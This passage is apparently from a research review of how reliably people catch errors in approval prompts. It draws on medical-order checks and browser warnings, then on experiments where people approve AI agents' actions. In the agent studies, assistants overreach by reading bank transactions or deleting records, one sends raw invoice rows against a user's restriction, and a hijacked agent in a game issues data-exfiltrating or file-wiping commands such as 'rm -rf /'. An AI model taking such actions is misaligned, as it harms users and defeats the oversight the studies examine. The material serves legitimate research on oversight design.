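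*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) compared reading entries aloud with double entry and visual checking, and found that reading aloud also caught more errors than visual checking. Reading aloud makes a person deal with every entry, whereas someone checking by eye can skim a column of figures and notice only that it looks right.

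Swain and Guttmann estimated a lower miss rate for checkers. They put it at 1 error in 10 when someone checks another person's routine work against written material, and 2 in 10 without the written material. Their checkers were trained staff verifying things like valve positions, while Barchard and Pace's students checked many sheets of figures. An approver's task is more like the valve check when the prompt shows one recipient and one amount, and more like the students' task when it shows a forty-row expense claim.

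Approving an agent's form is harder than the students' task for two reasons. The students had the correct values on paper in front of them, but an approver may have to find the invoice first, or may remember only roughly what they asked for. An agent's errors are also less likely to be typos that look odd on the page. For example, it may enter a correctly formatted account number that belongs to the wrong supplier.

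The second of these differences also limits double entry. If the agent has entered the wrong supplier's account number and the user retypes it from the agent's form, the two entries will match and the payment will still go to the wrong supplier. Retyping the number helps only when the user works from the invoice or from what they know.

### Missing what seldom appears

Barchard and Pace's students had reason to expect errors, as did the plant operators, but someone approving agents' actions may see hundreds of harmless prompts in a row. Experiments on visual search suggest that this alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for.

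Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search pictures of objects for tools, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Signal detection theory predicts that people will miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.

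People also speed up when targets are rare, and speed causes slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suspected that many people in such experiments had seen the target but had already pressed the key for "nothing there". When the researchers let people correct their last response, people caught many of their misses. The researchers concluded that the errors often came from carrying out the response rather than from seeing or identifying the target.

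Someone who corrects a miss without seeing the picture again must have noticed something about the target. The share of misses that people correct is therefore a rough estimate of the share that were slips. It could be too low, because people don't notice every slip, or too high, because some corrections may be second thoughts about a picture they were unsure of. In Fleck and Mitroff's task, the share was large enough for them to doubt that the rarity of targets is a general cause of high miss rates.

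Much of the original concern returned when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same chance to correct themselves in a harder search through simulated X-rays of luggage. They gave their result in the title, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Hasty keypresses may account for most of the extra misses when the target is easy to recognise, but people often stop looking before they find a target hidden in clutter, so they don't know they have an error to correct.

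Mitroff himself, with a colleague, later reported a large effect of rarity in records from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of bags for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of that gap may be because players had seldom seen the rarest items and may not have known what they looked like. People approving an agent's actions have the same difficulty with an unusual kind of harmful command.

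Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests that a short chance to take back an approval would let people correct some errors. Many approval prompts don't offer one, because the software runs the action as soon as the person presses Yes. A user who realises half a second later that the command said `--delete` has noticed the mistake, as the people who corrected themselves in the laboratory did, but the command may already have deleted the branches.

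### Which of these rates apply to approval prompts

The error rates for pressing and typing apply best to approving and editing agents' actions, because the hand movements are the same. A reasonable working assumption is that people who have already decided, and are choosing between two clearly labelled answers, press the wrong one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 times, with the higher rate for people in a hurry. Stray keypresses from other work would add to these errors, depending on how often prompts interrupt people who are typing. The figure of 1 error in 1,000 per digit can be used for edited amounts and account numbers, though it comes from estimates for plant operators.

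With visual checking, the ranking of the methods is more likely to hold than the thirtyfold difference. That number depends on the length of the sheets, the students' effort and the kinds of error they made, and a one-line payment is much easier to check. The search experiments are also a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. People looking for a tool know what a tool looks like, but the same deletion command can be harmless in one repository and disastrous in another, so an approver's miss rate depends on knowledge that no search task measures.

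The instrument-reading figures hardly apply to approvals. An operator who misreads a digital display 1 time in 1,000 is looking for a number to use, but an approver may not care what the command says. Every rate in this section comes from people who were trying to press, type, read or find the right thing, so none measures how often a person presses Yes without reading.

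## Experiments on warnings and confirmation steps in computing and medicine

Experiments on computer warnings come closer to measuring approvals given without reading. Researchers can interrupt a task with a dialog, change one detail and see whether people's answers change. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an experiment that showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that varied three features independently. Polite wording made users less likely to consent, although social psychologists had found that people agree more readily to polite requests. Button labels that presented the choice as voluntary also made consent less likely.

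Böhme and Köpsell think these users had already learned to click through dialogs by installing software, which usually requires accepting a long licence agreement. The more the consent dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more blindly users accepted it. The researchers looked at how long people took to respond and whether they opened the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones. If this explanation is right, people already have a habit of accepting when an agent shows them its first approval prompt.

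People often heed browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data collected by Firefox and Chrome to study more than 25 million warnings shown in ordinary use. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty encrypted connections, and 70 percent of Chrome's.

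Design probably explains part of that gap. Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning so that the safe choice stood out, and the share of people who followed its advice rose from 37 to 62 percent. Continuing isn't always a mistake, though, since a site's security certificate can expire without anyone attacking the connection. Browsers show these warnings only when they detect a problem, whereas agents ask for approval of every action of a given type, so a user can't infer from the prompt alone that something may be wrong.

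### Making people look at the key field

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways of drawing attention to the one line in a dialog that should decide the answer. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them a dollar to review three games on what appeared to be other companies' websites. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which told participants that the game needed a new version of Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in and then showed an imitation Windows dialog offering to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra i and zeros in place of the o's, for others. Each person saw one dialog, and 2,277 people reached that stage.

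With the plain dialog, people installed the suspicious program almost as often as the genuine one. The table compares that dialog with five of the alternatives.

| Version of the dialog | Installed the genuine program | Installed the suspicious program | Installed the suspicious program and could not pick out its publisher afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Pop-up asking the person to look at the publisher, dismissed with OK | 68% | 55% | 46% |
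| Publisher in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Publisher's name appearing gradually over four seconds | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Person has to retype the publisher's name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

The waits and the typing delayed only the install option, and anyone could cancel at once. The pop-up was the design most like an ordinary "Are you sure?" box, and it did so poorly that the researchers dropped it from their next experiment.

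Retyping cut suspicious installations by nearly half and left genuine ones about the same. Participants became better at telling the two programs apart; if retyping had only made approval tedious or made them warier, both kinds of installation should have fallen. The installation percentages imply that sensitivity (d′), the signal detection measure of this ability, rose from less than 0.1 with the plain dialog to about 0.7 with retyping. The highlight with a five-second wait did about as well.

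Even so, 31 of the 96 people who had to retype the suspicious name installed the program, and 23 of those 31 could identify the publisher afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They had read the dialog and then made a mistake, and drawing more attention to the name wouldn't have changed their minds about antivirus software.

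The team then tested a different decision, in which an application asked 573 people for either a harmless website cookie or access to every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 57 percent granted the harmless request and 51 percent the dangerous one. When the highlight came with a ten-second wait, those figures fell to 24 and 19 percent. People refused most requests of both kinds, so the longer wait had mostly made them give up. Retyping again did best, with 2 of 28 people granting access to all their files and 7 of 30 accepting the cookie. But the groups were small, and retyping was significantly better than the plain dialog only when the researchers excluded people who had knowingly granted the dangerous permission.

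### After many repetitions

Participants in those two experiments saw a single dialog. For the third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues wanted people who had stopped paying attention, so they asked participants to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. Yes was the only answer available, and a status line showed participants a useless count of the questions they had dismissed. After many rounds, the researchers replaced the count with an instruction to press No.

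People whose dialog made them wait for the status line, swipe across it or retype it were two to three times as likely as the control group to follow the instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow-on-black text worked well the first time people saw it, but the researchers came to doubt that it would keep working once people got used to it. The difference is probably that people can stop noticing a colour but have to look at a line to retype it. The exercise lasted only minutes, though, and participants had nothing to lose by pressing Yes.

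Changing a warning's appearance can restore attention temporarily. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and Wogalter in which people grew used to one warning design and became more alert when they saw a new one. They became inattentive again when the old design returned. Anthony Vance, a professor at Brigham Young University, has tried warnings that move or zoom, according to Pindrop's report on one of his talks. CIO (2017) reported that Vance found small but noticeable changes made alerts harder to ignore.

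If people read warnings because they are novel, designers have to keep changing them. But people rely on a stable layout to press the right answer, and Bell and Williams estimate that inconsistent displays can triple the error rate. Rearranging an approval prompt to keep it novel might therefore lead people to read it more but also to make more slips. It would be safer to vary the emphasis on the details and keep the answers in the same place.

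Vance also worked with Google's Chrome engineers to find moments when a message would interfere less with what the person was doing, such as after a video had finished or while a page was loading. People were significantly less likely to ignore messages that arrived at these moments. An agent usually asks for approval when it reaches the action, which may interrupt the person in the middle of something else. Because the action is on hold anyway, the software could often wait a minute before asking.

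### Orders placed for the wrong patient

Doctors order drugs, scans and blood tests through hospital software, and occasionally place an order in the wrong patient's record. These errors are hard to count because the order itself can look sensible. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched the software's records for a sequence they called "retract-and-reorder", in which a doctor orders a drug for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for someone else within another ten minutes.

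The sequence can also occur without a wrong-patient order, as when a doctor cancels a duplicate order and then happens to prescribe the same drug for the next patient. The team therefore telephoned doctors soon after the event and confirmed 170 of 223 cases, or 76 percent, as wrong-patient orders. Using this measure, they estimated that doctors at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. That is 58 in every 100,000 orders, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Earlier estimates from voluntary reports were about nine a year at an average hospital.

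Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 doctors and other staff who place orders, covering 901,776 ordering sessions. One group used the software as before. A second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click to confirm them. A third group had to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open.

Clicking to confirm lowered the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 28 percent), and re-entry lowered them by 40 percent (29 to 50 percent). If 58 in 100,000 orders went to the wrong patient without a check, about 49 would with the click and about 35 with re-entry.

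The real reduction may have been larger. About a quarter of the events the measure counts aren't wrong-patient orders, and an identity check has no obvious reason to affect those. If re-entry didn't affect them, it would have prevented about half of the true errors. But the measure includes only errors that doctors noticed and corrected within minutes. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, defend using such near misses, arguing that they have the same causes as errors that reach patients and are up to 100 times as common. That seems reasonable for a slip that a doctor might or might not notice. It is less convincing when a doctor firmly believes the wrong record is the right one, because that doctor has no reason to cancel the order.

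Re-entry added about 6.6 seconds to each ordering session, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Recycling an Old Column* (2012). That comes to 183 hours per 100,000 sessions. Preventing one wrong-patient order would take about eight hours of staff time if each session contained a single order, and proportionally less if doctors placed several at a time. Doctors would soon have caught most of the prevented errors anyway. Staff still accepted both checks well.

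### Pausing, typing and telling patients apart

Re-entry makes people produce the patient's details instead of recognising them, which is the most likely reason it worked better than clicking. It also slows them down, and a pause may help by itself. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study at five emergency departments in New York City, where the software made doctors wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, a drop of 30 percent, and each error averted took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. The study compared rates before and after the change, so it is weaker evidence than Adelman's trial. Still, the reduction was nearly twice what the trial found for a click without a compulsory wait.

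A plain click to confirm has sometimes worked better. Patient Safety Solutions also describes work by Wilcox and colleagues in which staff clicked Yes beside the patient's name and record number, and notes written in the wrong patient's record fell by 40 percent. One trial is therefore not enough to conclude that clicking to confirm is nearly worthless, though it is the only one of these studies to compare a click with re-entry directly.

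*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a stricter form of re-entry at a hospital in the Bronx. Doctors typed the patient's initials and year of birth. If the details didn't match, they could try once more in case they had mistyped, and the software blocked the order after a second mismatch. Errors fell from about six a week to four. The pilot lasted eight weeks and had no control group, and the hospital had chosen the department because it had so many errors, so some of the drop could be chance.

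Interviews from Adelman's project help explain why none of these checks came close to eliminating the problem. Spector and colleagues report that 80.6 percent of confirmed wrong-patient orders followed an interruption. The doctor had typically lost track of which patient's record was open. Only 10.6 percent came from clicking on the name next to the intended one, which experts had suspected was the cause. Someone who is interrupted while answering an agent's prompt could lose track in the same way.

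Spector and colleagues also describe a trial that tested a US government guide's recommendation to let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Researchers randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians, who placed 12.1 million orders, to a limit of one or four open records. Those limited to one did not make fewer wrong-patient errors. By analogy, limiting programmers to one agent at a time might not make them less likely to approve the wrong agent's command, although clinicians who are allowed four records may not often open all four.

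Making patients easier to tell apart has reduced wrong-patient orders without adding a step or taking any of the doctor's time. Newborns often have no first name yet, and hospitals used to list them as "Babygirl Jackson" or "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University describes a 50-bed intensive care unit that switched to names built from the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent in a before-and-after comparison. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, an observational study of 2.6 million orders, found fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's photograph was on the screen. The equivalent for an agent deleting branches would be a prompt that makes a colleague's shared branch look very different from a local one.

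An identity check covers only who the patient is, but doctors also make mistakes in other details, such as the dose. In one year of records from Spector's health system, clinicians cancelled and replaced 20,153 medication orders with only the dose changed, and 5,764 with only the patient changed. Not all of the original orders were errors. A change from 29 to 30 units of insulin may just reflect what the pharmacy has, whereas a change from 3 to 30 almost certainly corrects a slip.

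### Alerts that doctors override

The identity checks appeared regardless of what the doctor was ordering. Hospital software also produces alerts about particular orders, for instance when a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. When doctors override many of these alerts, dismissing them and continuing with the order, people commonly blame alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) argues that this term is poorly defined and distinguishes two possible meanings.

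Doctors may override alerts because of overload, when many complicated patients leave them little attention for sorting useful alerts from useless ones. They may also get used to a particular alert and become desensitised to it. Overloaded doctors should override more alerts on busy days, even unfamiliar ones, whereas desensitised doctors should override familiar alerts more often, even on quiet days. The remedies also differ for programmers approving an agent's actions. An overloaded programmer needs fewer decisions or more time, while a desensitised one might be helped by a standing rule that removes the repeated prompt and leaves the unusual ones.

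Many overrides are correct. The doctor may already know about a drug interaction and plan to monitor it, or the record may list an allergy that the patient doesn't have. So an override rate, like an approval rate, can't measure how well people are checking. Someone has to review the patients' records to find out which overrides were right.

Dismissing an alert can also be right at the time and harmful later. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and seeing an alert about the patient's resuscitation plan. The clinician dismissed it because "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority". That was probably sensible, but the plan still needed updating, and the clinician now had to remember to do it. Others in the study reported less fatigue where alerts were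 so unhelpful that staff no longer relied on them, so low fatigue can mean that people have given up on the alerts.

*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* attributes a steady rise in alerts and reminders for family doctors partly to advances in medical knowledge and partly to the software that manages patients' data. Each new alert may be justified on its own, but it leaves doctors with less attention for all the others, and the people who add it are rarely the ones affected.

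### How agent approval differs

Approving an agent's command differs from installing a plug-in or prescribing a drug, and the differences affect some of these findings more than others.

The biggest problem with applying the hospital results to AI agents is probably the number of prompts. Adelman's trial averaged 224 ordering sessions per person and ran from December 2010 to June 2011, so a typical participant saw the check about once a day. Claude Code can ask for approval dozens of times in one job. At 6.6 seconds each, re-entry on forty prompts would take more than four minutes, and people would look for ways around it, such as copying the required text without thinking. The 40 percent reduction is therefore a better guide to occasional, consequential actions like payments than to frequent, routine commands. For routine commands, the closest comparison is Bravo-Lillo's third experiment,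 in which forcing attention worked better than colour after many repetitions, though over only five minutes.

The stakes in these experiments can be higher or lower than when people approve an agent's actions. A wrong drug order can kill, which may make doctors more careful than most people approving an agent's file changes. The people reviewing games for a dollar had less reason to care. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which people banked online while increasingly alarming signs suggested that it was unsafe. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. Testers who approve an agent's actions on a made-up project are also playing a role, so they may approve more than they would on their own computers.

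The most important consideration in choosing a check is who specified the action. A doctor who orders a drug knows which patient it is for, and re-entry works by making the doctor recall that intention and compare it with the open record. Similarly, a user who has asked an agent to pay a particular plumber $400 can supply the name and amount from memory. When the agent composed the command, the user may have no intention detailed enough to compare. Installing a plug-in is closer to this second case, because the person has to judge a program someone else wrote from a few lines of text. The participants who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed it anyway had read the key line correctly, but they also needed to know what it implied. Likewise, retyping `origin` doesn't help a user who doesn't know that it means the shared server.

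## Experiments on people approving single agent actions

Several researchers have planted bad actions among an agent's requests and recorded how people responded. Anthropic published the largest of these experiments on 7 August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned approvals.

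Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command and 910 approved it. The sampling error on that percentage is about two points either way, so another thousand testers from the same pool would probably have refused it at a similar rate.

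### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

Anthropic compared the testers with its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reported that the reviewer alone stopped 800 commands and the person alone stopped 6. The other two cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
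| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), compared with 937 (89.0 percent) for the reviewer alone and 143 for the person alone.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands the reviewer blocked. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the reviewer. Bell and Swain allowed for this kind of dependence in control rooms.

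The table combines decisions that the person and the reviewer made separately. Someone who saw only the prompts a reviewer had already passed might read them more closely, because almost anything harmful left among them would be subtle, or might assume that the checking was done. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). That advice is compatible with the experiment, because checking one change to a live database is a different task from coming across a bad command while writing code, as the testers did.

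### How much of the failure is fatigue

The testers did worse as their sessions went on, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Yet more than four in five testers approved the command even when it came early. If all 1,053 had done as well as the early group, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have gone through. By this estimate, the decline during sessions explains only about 36 of the 910 wrong approvals, or 4 percent. It would explain more if everyone worked through hundreds of prompts a day, but it could not lower the share of commands stopped by more than 17 percentage points, because testers stopped only about 17 percent at the start.

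Some of the early failure may have come from fatigue that testers brought with them. Anyone who had used a coding agent before had probably already approved hundreds of harmless commands, and Böhme and Köpsell thought that people learn to click through dialogs from years of installing software. The experiment could measure how much attention people lost during a session, but not how much they had lost before it.

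The decline may have causes other than lost attention. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented in the late group. The late testers may also have been reading the prompts but requiring stronger evidence of danger before refusing, as signal detection theory predicts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of harmless commands people refused at each stage, which would help to distinguish a stricter standard from lost attention.

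### Objections to the experiment

The testers had nothing to lose, because they were working in a disposable test environment. A tester who recognised a command to delete every file could reasonably have let it run. In the banking experiment by Schechter and colleagues, people playing a role ignored every warning sign twice as often as people using their own passwords. If Anthropic's testers would likewise have missed half as many dangerous commands on their own machines, they would have caught 57 percent, which is four times the published figure but still well short of the reviewer's 89 percent.

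Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment also can't show how much carefulness varies between people. A catch rate of 13.6 percent could mean that about one tester in seven catches nearly everything and the rest catch nothing, or that every tester catches about one command in seven. Only in the first case could a company find its careful reviewers and send them the important decisions.

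Anthropic ran the experiment and published the result in the same article that announced its automated reviewer as the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The article gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was, or whether the commands resembled those that Anthropic had built the reviewer to stop. The article also describes the testers inconsistently, as "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, and these groups could differ a lot in how well they know the command line.

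The experiment also doesn't show how often the reviewer blocks harmless commands. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, one of its customers, had included a block, so the reviewer lets most work through. But that figure doesn't separate wrong blocks from correct ones.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, accepted the main conclusion the next day. "Confirmation fatigue is real", he wrote, and asking people to click OK every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the reviewer would still have let 11 percent of the harmful actions through, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to resist deliberate attacks. He plans to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would make a wrong decision by the person or the reviewer matter less.

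### People who know they are looking for threats

A browser game offers some evidence on whether programmers can recognise dangerous commands. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. In the game's story, something has taken over the agent, so some threats are disguised attacks. Others are simply destructive, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on the machine.

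Players stopped 88.3 percent of the obviously destructive commands, which are probably the closest to Anthropic's clearly dangerous ones, compared with 13.6 percent for Anthropic's testers. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew that their task was to catch them. Many players may also have been unusually knowledgeable, since the game attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

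Players did much worse when the danger lay outside the command. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7 percent of the time, more often than any other threat. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and players could see the script's contents in the agent's history just above the prompt.

Players also refused many harmless commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/` 45 percent of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. It starts with the same letters as the command that wipes the machine, whereas `npm run` starts like commands programmers type routinely. Players seem to have judged commands by these familiar openings, which fits Rasmussen's rule-based behaviour.

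Results varied widely between players. Seven percent approved every command, and 35.2 percent caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. A typical run had about ten commands and three or four threats, so luck accounts for some of the variation. Misses also rose towards the end of runs of every length, but this is weak evidence of fatigue because, as scalex.dev notes, the cause may have been stress as time ran out.

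### Actions that nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by Ting Yan reports a preregistered experiment with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each received $10 to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel arrangements. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

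All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions, including the amount, recipient or data involved. They differed in how they gave permission:

- One group of 34 approved or denied every action.
- For a second group of 44, a model had screened the actions beforehand. It let 8 run and put 10 to the person, including all 7 overreach actions.
- The remaining 35 first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

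People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the required actions. The group with a screening model blocked 53.9 percent, and the group with their own rules blocked about 40 percent. The table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when a prompt for it appeared.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Model screened first | Set their own rules |
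|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
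| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Not all of these approvals were errors in the ordinary sense, because Yan counted any action the assigned task hadn't called for as overreach, even if the person might welcome it. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, and someone who approved travel insurance may have wanted it. Excluding the airport call, the people who decided on every action blocked 68 percent of the overreaching actions. A third of them let the assistant permanently delete a work record or read their private messages, which is harder to explain as something they wanted. But the record and the messages were fictional, so participants had little reason to protect them.

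In the screening model's group, seven of the ten prompts were overreach, compared with seven of eighteen for the people who saw everything, and they spent longer on each decision (about 12 seconds, compared with 8). Signal detection theory predicts that they would refuse more of the bad actions, but they refused slightly fewer. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in groups of this size, so it suggests at most that removing harmless prompts didn't produce a large improvement in this setting.

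### Rules that mostly said "ask"

After adjustment for which actions people saw and in what order, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided each action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a screening model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Both differences run against the expectation that standing rules would protect people best, since a rule of "never" still applies when people are tired.

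The rules failed to protect people mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The participants faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

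The damage came from what they approved at the prompts. If they had kept the same rules but approved only 40 percent of the prompts, as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61 percent of the overreach, which is marginally better than deciding everything one action at a time.

It is unclear why these people approved so much more. Selection explains part of the difference, because someone firmly opposed to an assistant reading their messages would have chosen "never" and not seen the prompt. But it can't explain all of it, because even if we count every automatic block as a refused prompt, the approval rate falls only from 67 to 58 percent, still well above 40. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. We can't test that idea with Yan's data, but participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including the group that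 blocked least.

People's approvals didn't always match their earlier opinions either. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about whether the assistant should ever take similar actions. In 56 cases, a person had answered "never" about an overreach action but then set a rule that sent it to an approval prompt, and 24 of those 56 were approved. People may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the details, or they may have found it harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding request than an abstract one.

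Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. The later recruits could have differed from the earlier ones in ways that random assignment would have evened out, so Yan repeated the analysis on the 94 people from the original recruitment, only 16 of whom had set rules. The rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that decided each action (interval, 9.8 to 40.2), so the extra recruits didn't create the result. However, the breakdown of what happened at the prompts was exploratory, and one simulated day of about eleven minutes can't show how people would revise their rules after a month.

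### Showing what the action would do

The experiments so far compared people, rules and reviewers without varying the approval prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied it in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which studies actions that look acceptable on their own but break a restriction the user set earlier. In their example, the user asks an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the restriction.

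Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen across four screens, made 12 decisions each. Half of the proposals were harmful. The last column of the table gives sensitivity (d′), calculated from the two approval rates.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.3 |
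| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.4 |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.8 |

The fourth screen showed the restriction at the top, in the user's own words. In the invoice example, it showed just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent proposed to send it to the auditor. The person had to decide whether that would break the restriction.

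People approved fewer harmful actions with each step down the table. They also refused slightly more harmless ones, but this change was much smaller, so most of the gain came from judging the actions better. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from adding information. The rest, between the third and fourth screens, is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate an adjusted improvement of 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. They hadn't preregistered the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

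These results make it harder to blame every wrong approval on carelessness, because someone who saw only the short description couldn't have known about the raw invoice rows, however carefully they read. But people still approved about a quarter of the harmful proposals on the best screen, even though every relevant fact was available and half of the proposals were harmful. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the third and fourth screens each had 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

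Reading forty prompts at 33 seconds each would take about 22 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the short descriptions. A programmer waiting for an agent to finish a job may be less willing to spend 33 seconds on each decision than a volunteer in a 20-minute study.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

People stopped between about one in seven and about two in three of the bad actions, depending on the study, so a "human catch rate" taken from any one study would be misleading. The table compares the studies. Where a study tested several forms of approval, the table uses the plainest one.

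| Experiment | Bad actions among those shown | Decisions per person | What people were there to do | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | Varied, some more than 50 | Write code | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 in 12 | 12 | Review an agent's proposals | 45% |
| Yan, every action | 7 in 18 | 18 | Supervise an assistant | 60% |
| scalex.dev, all threats | About 1 in 3 | About 10 | Catch threats against the clock | About 66% |

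The rarity of bad actions could in theory explain nearly all of the gap between Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action had a sensitivity of about 1.8, judging by how many overreach and required actions they refused. By the formula given earlier, someone with that sensitivity trying to make as few errors as possible would stop 74 percent of bad actions when 7 in 18 actions are bad, but only 11 percent when 1 in 50 is.

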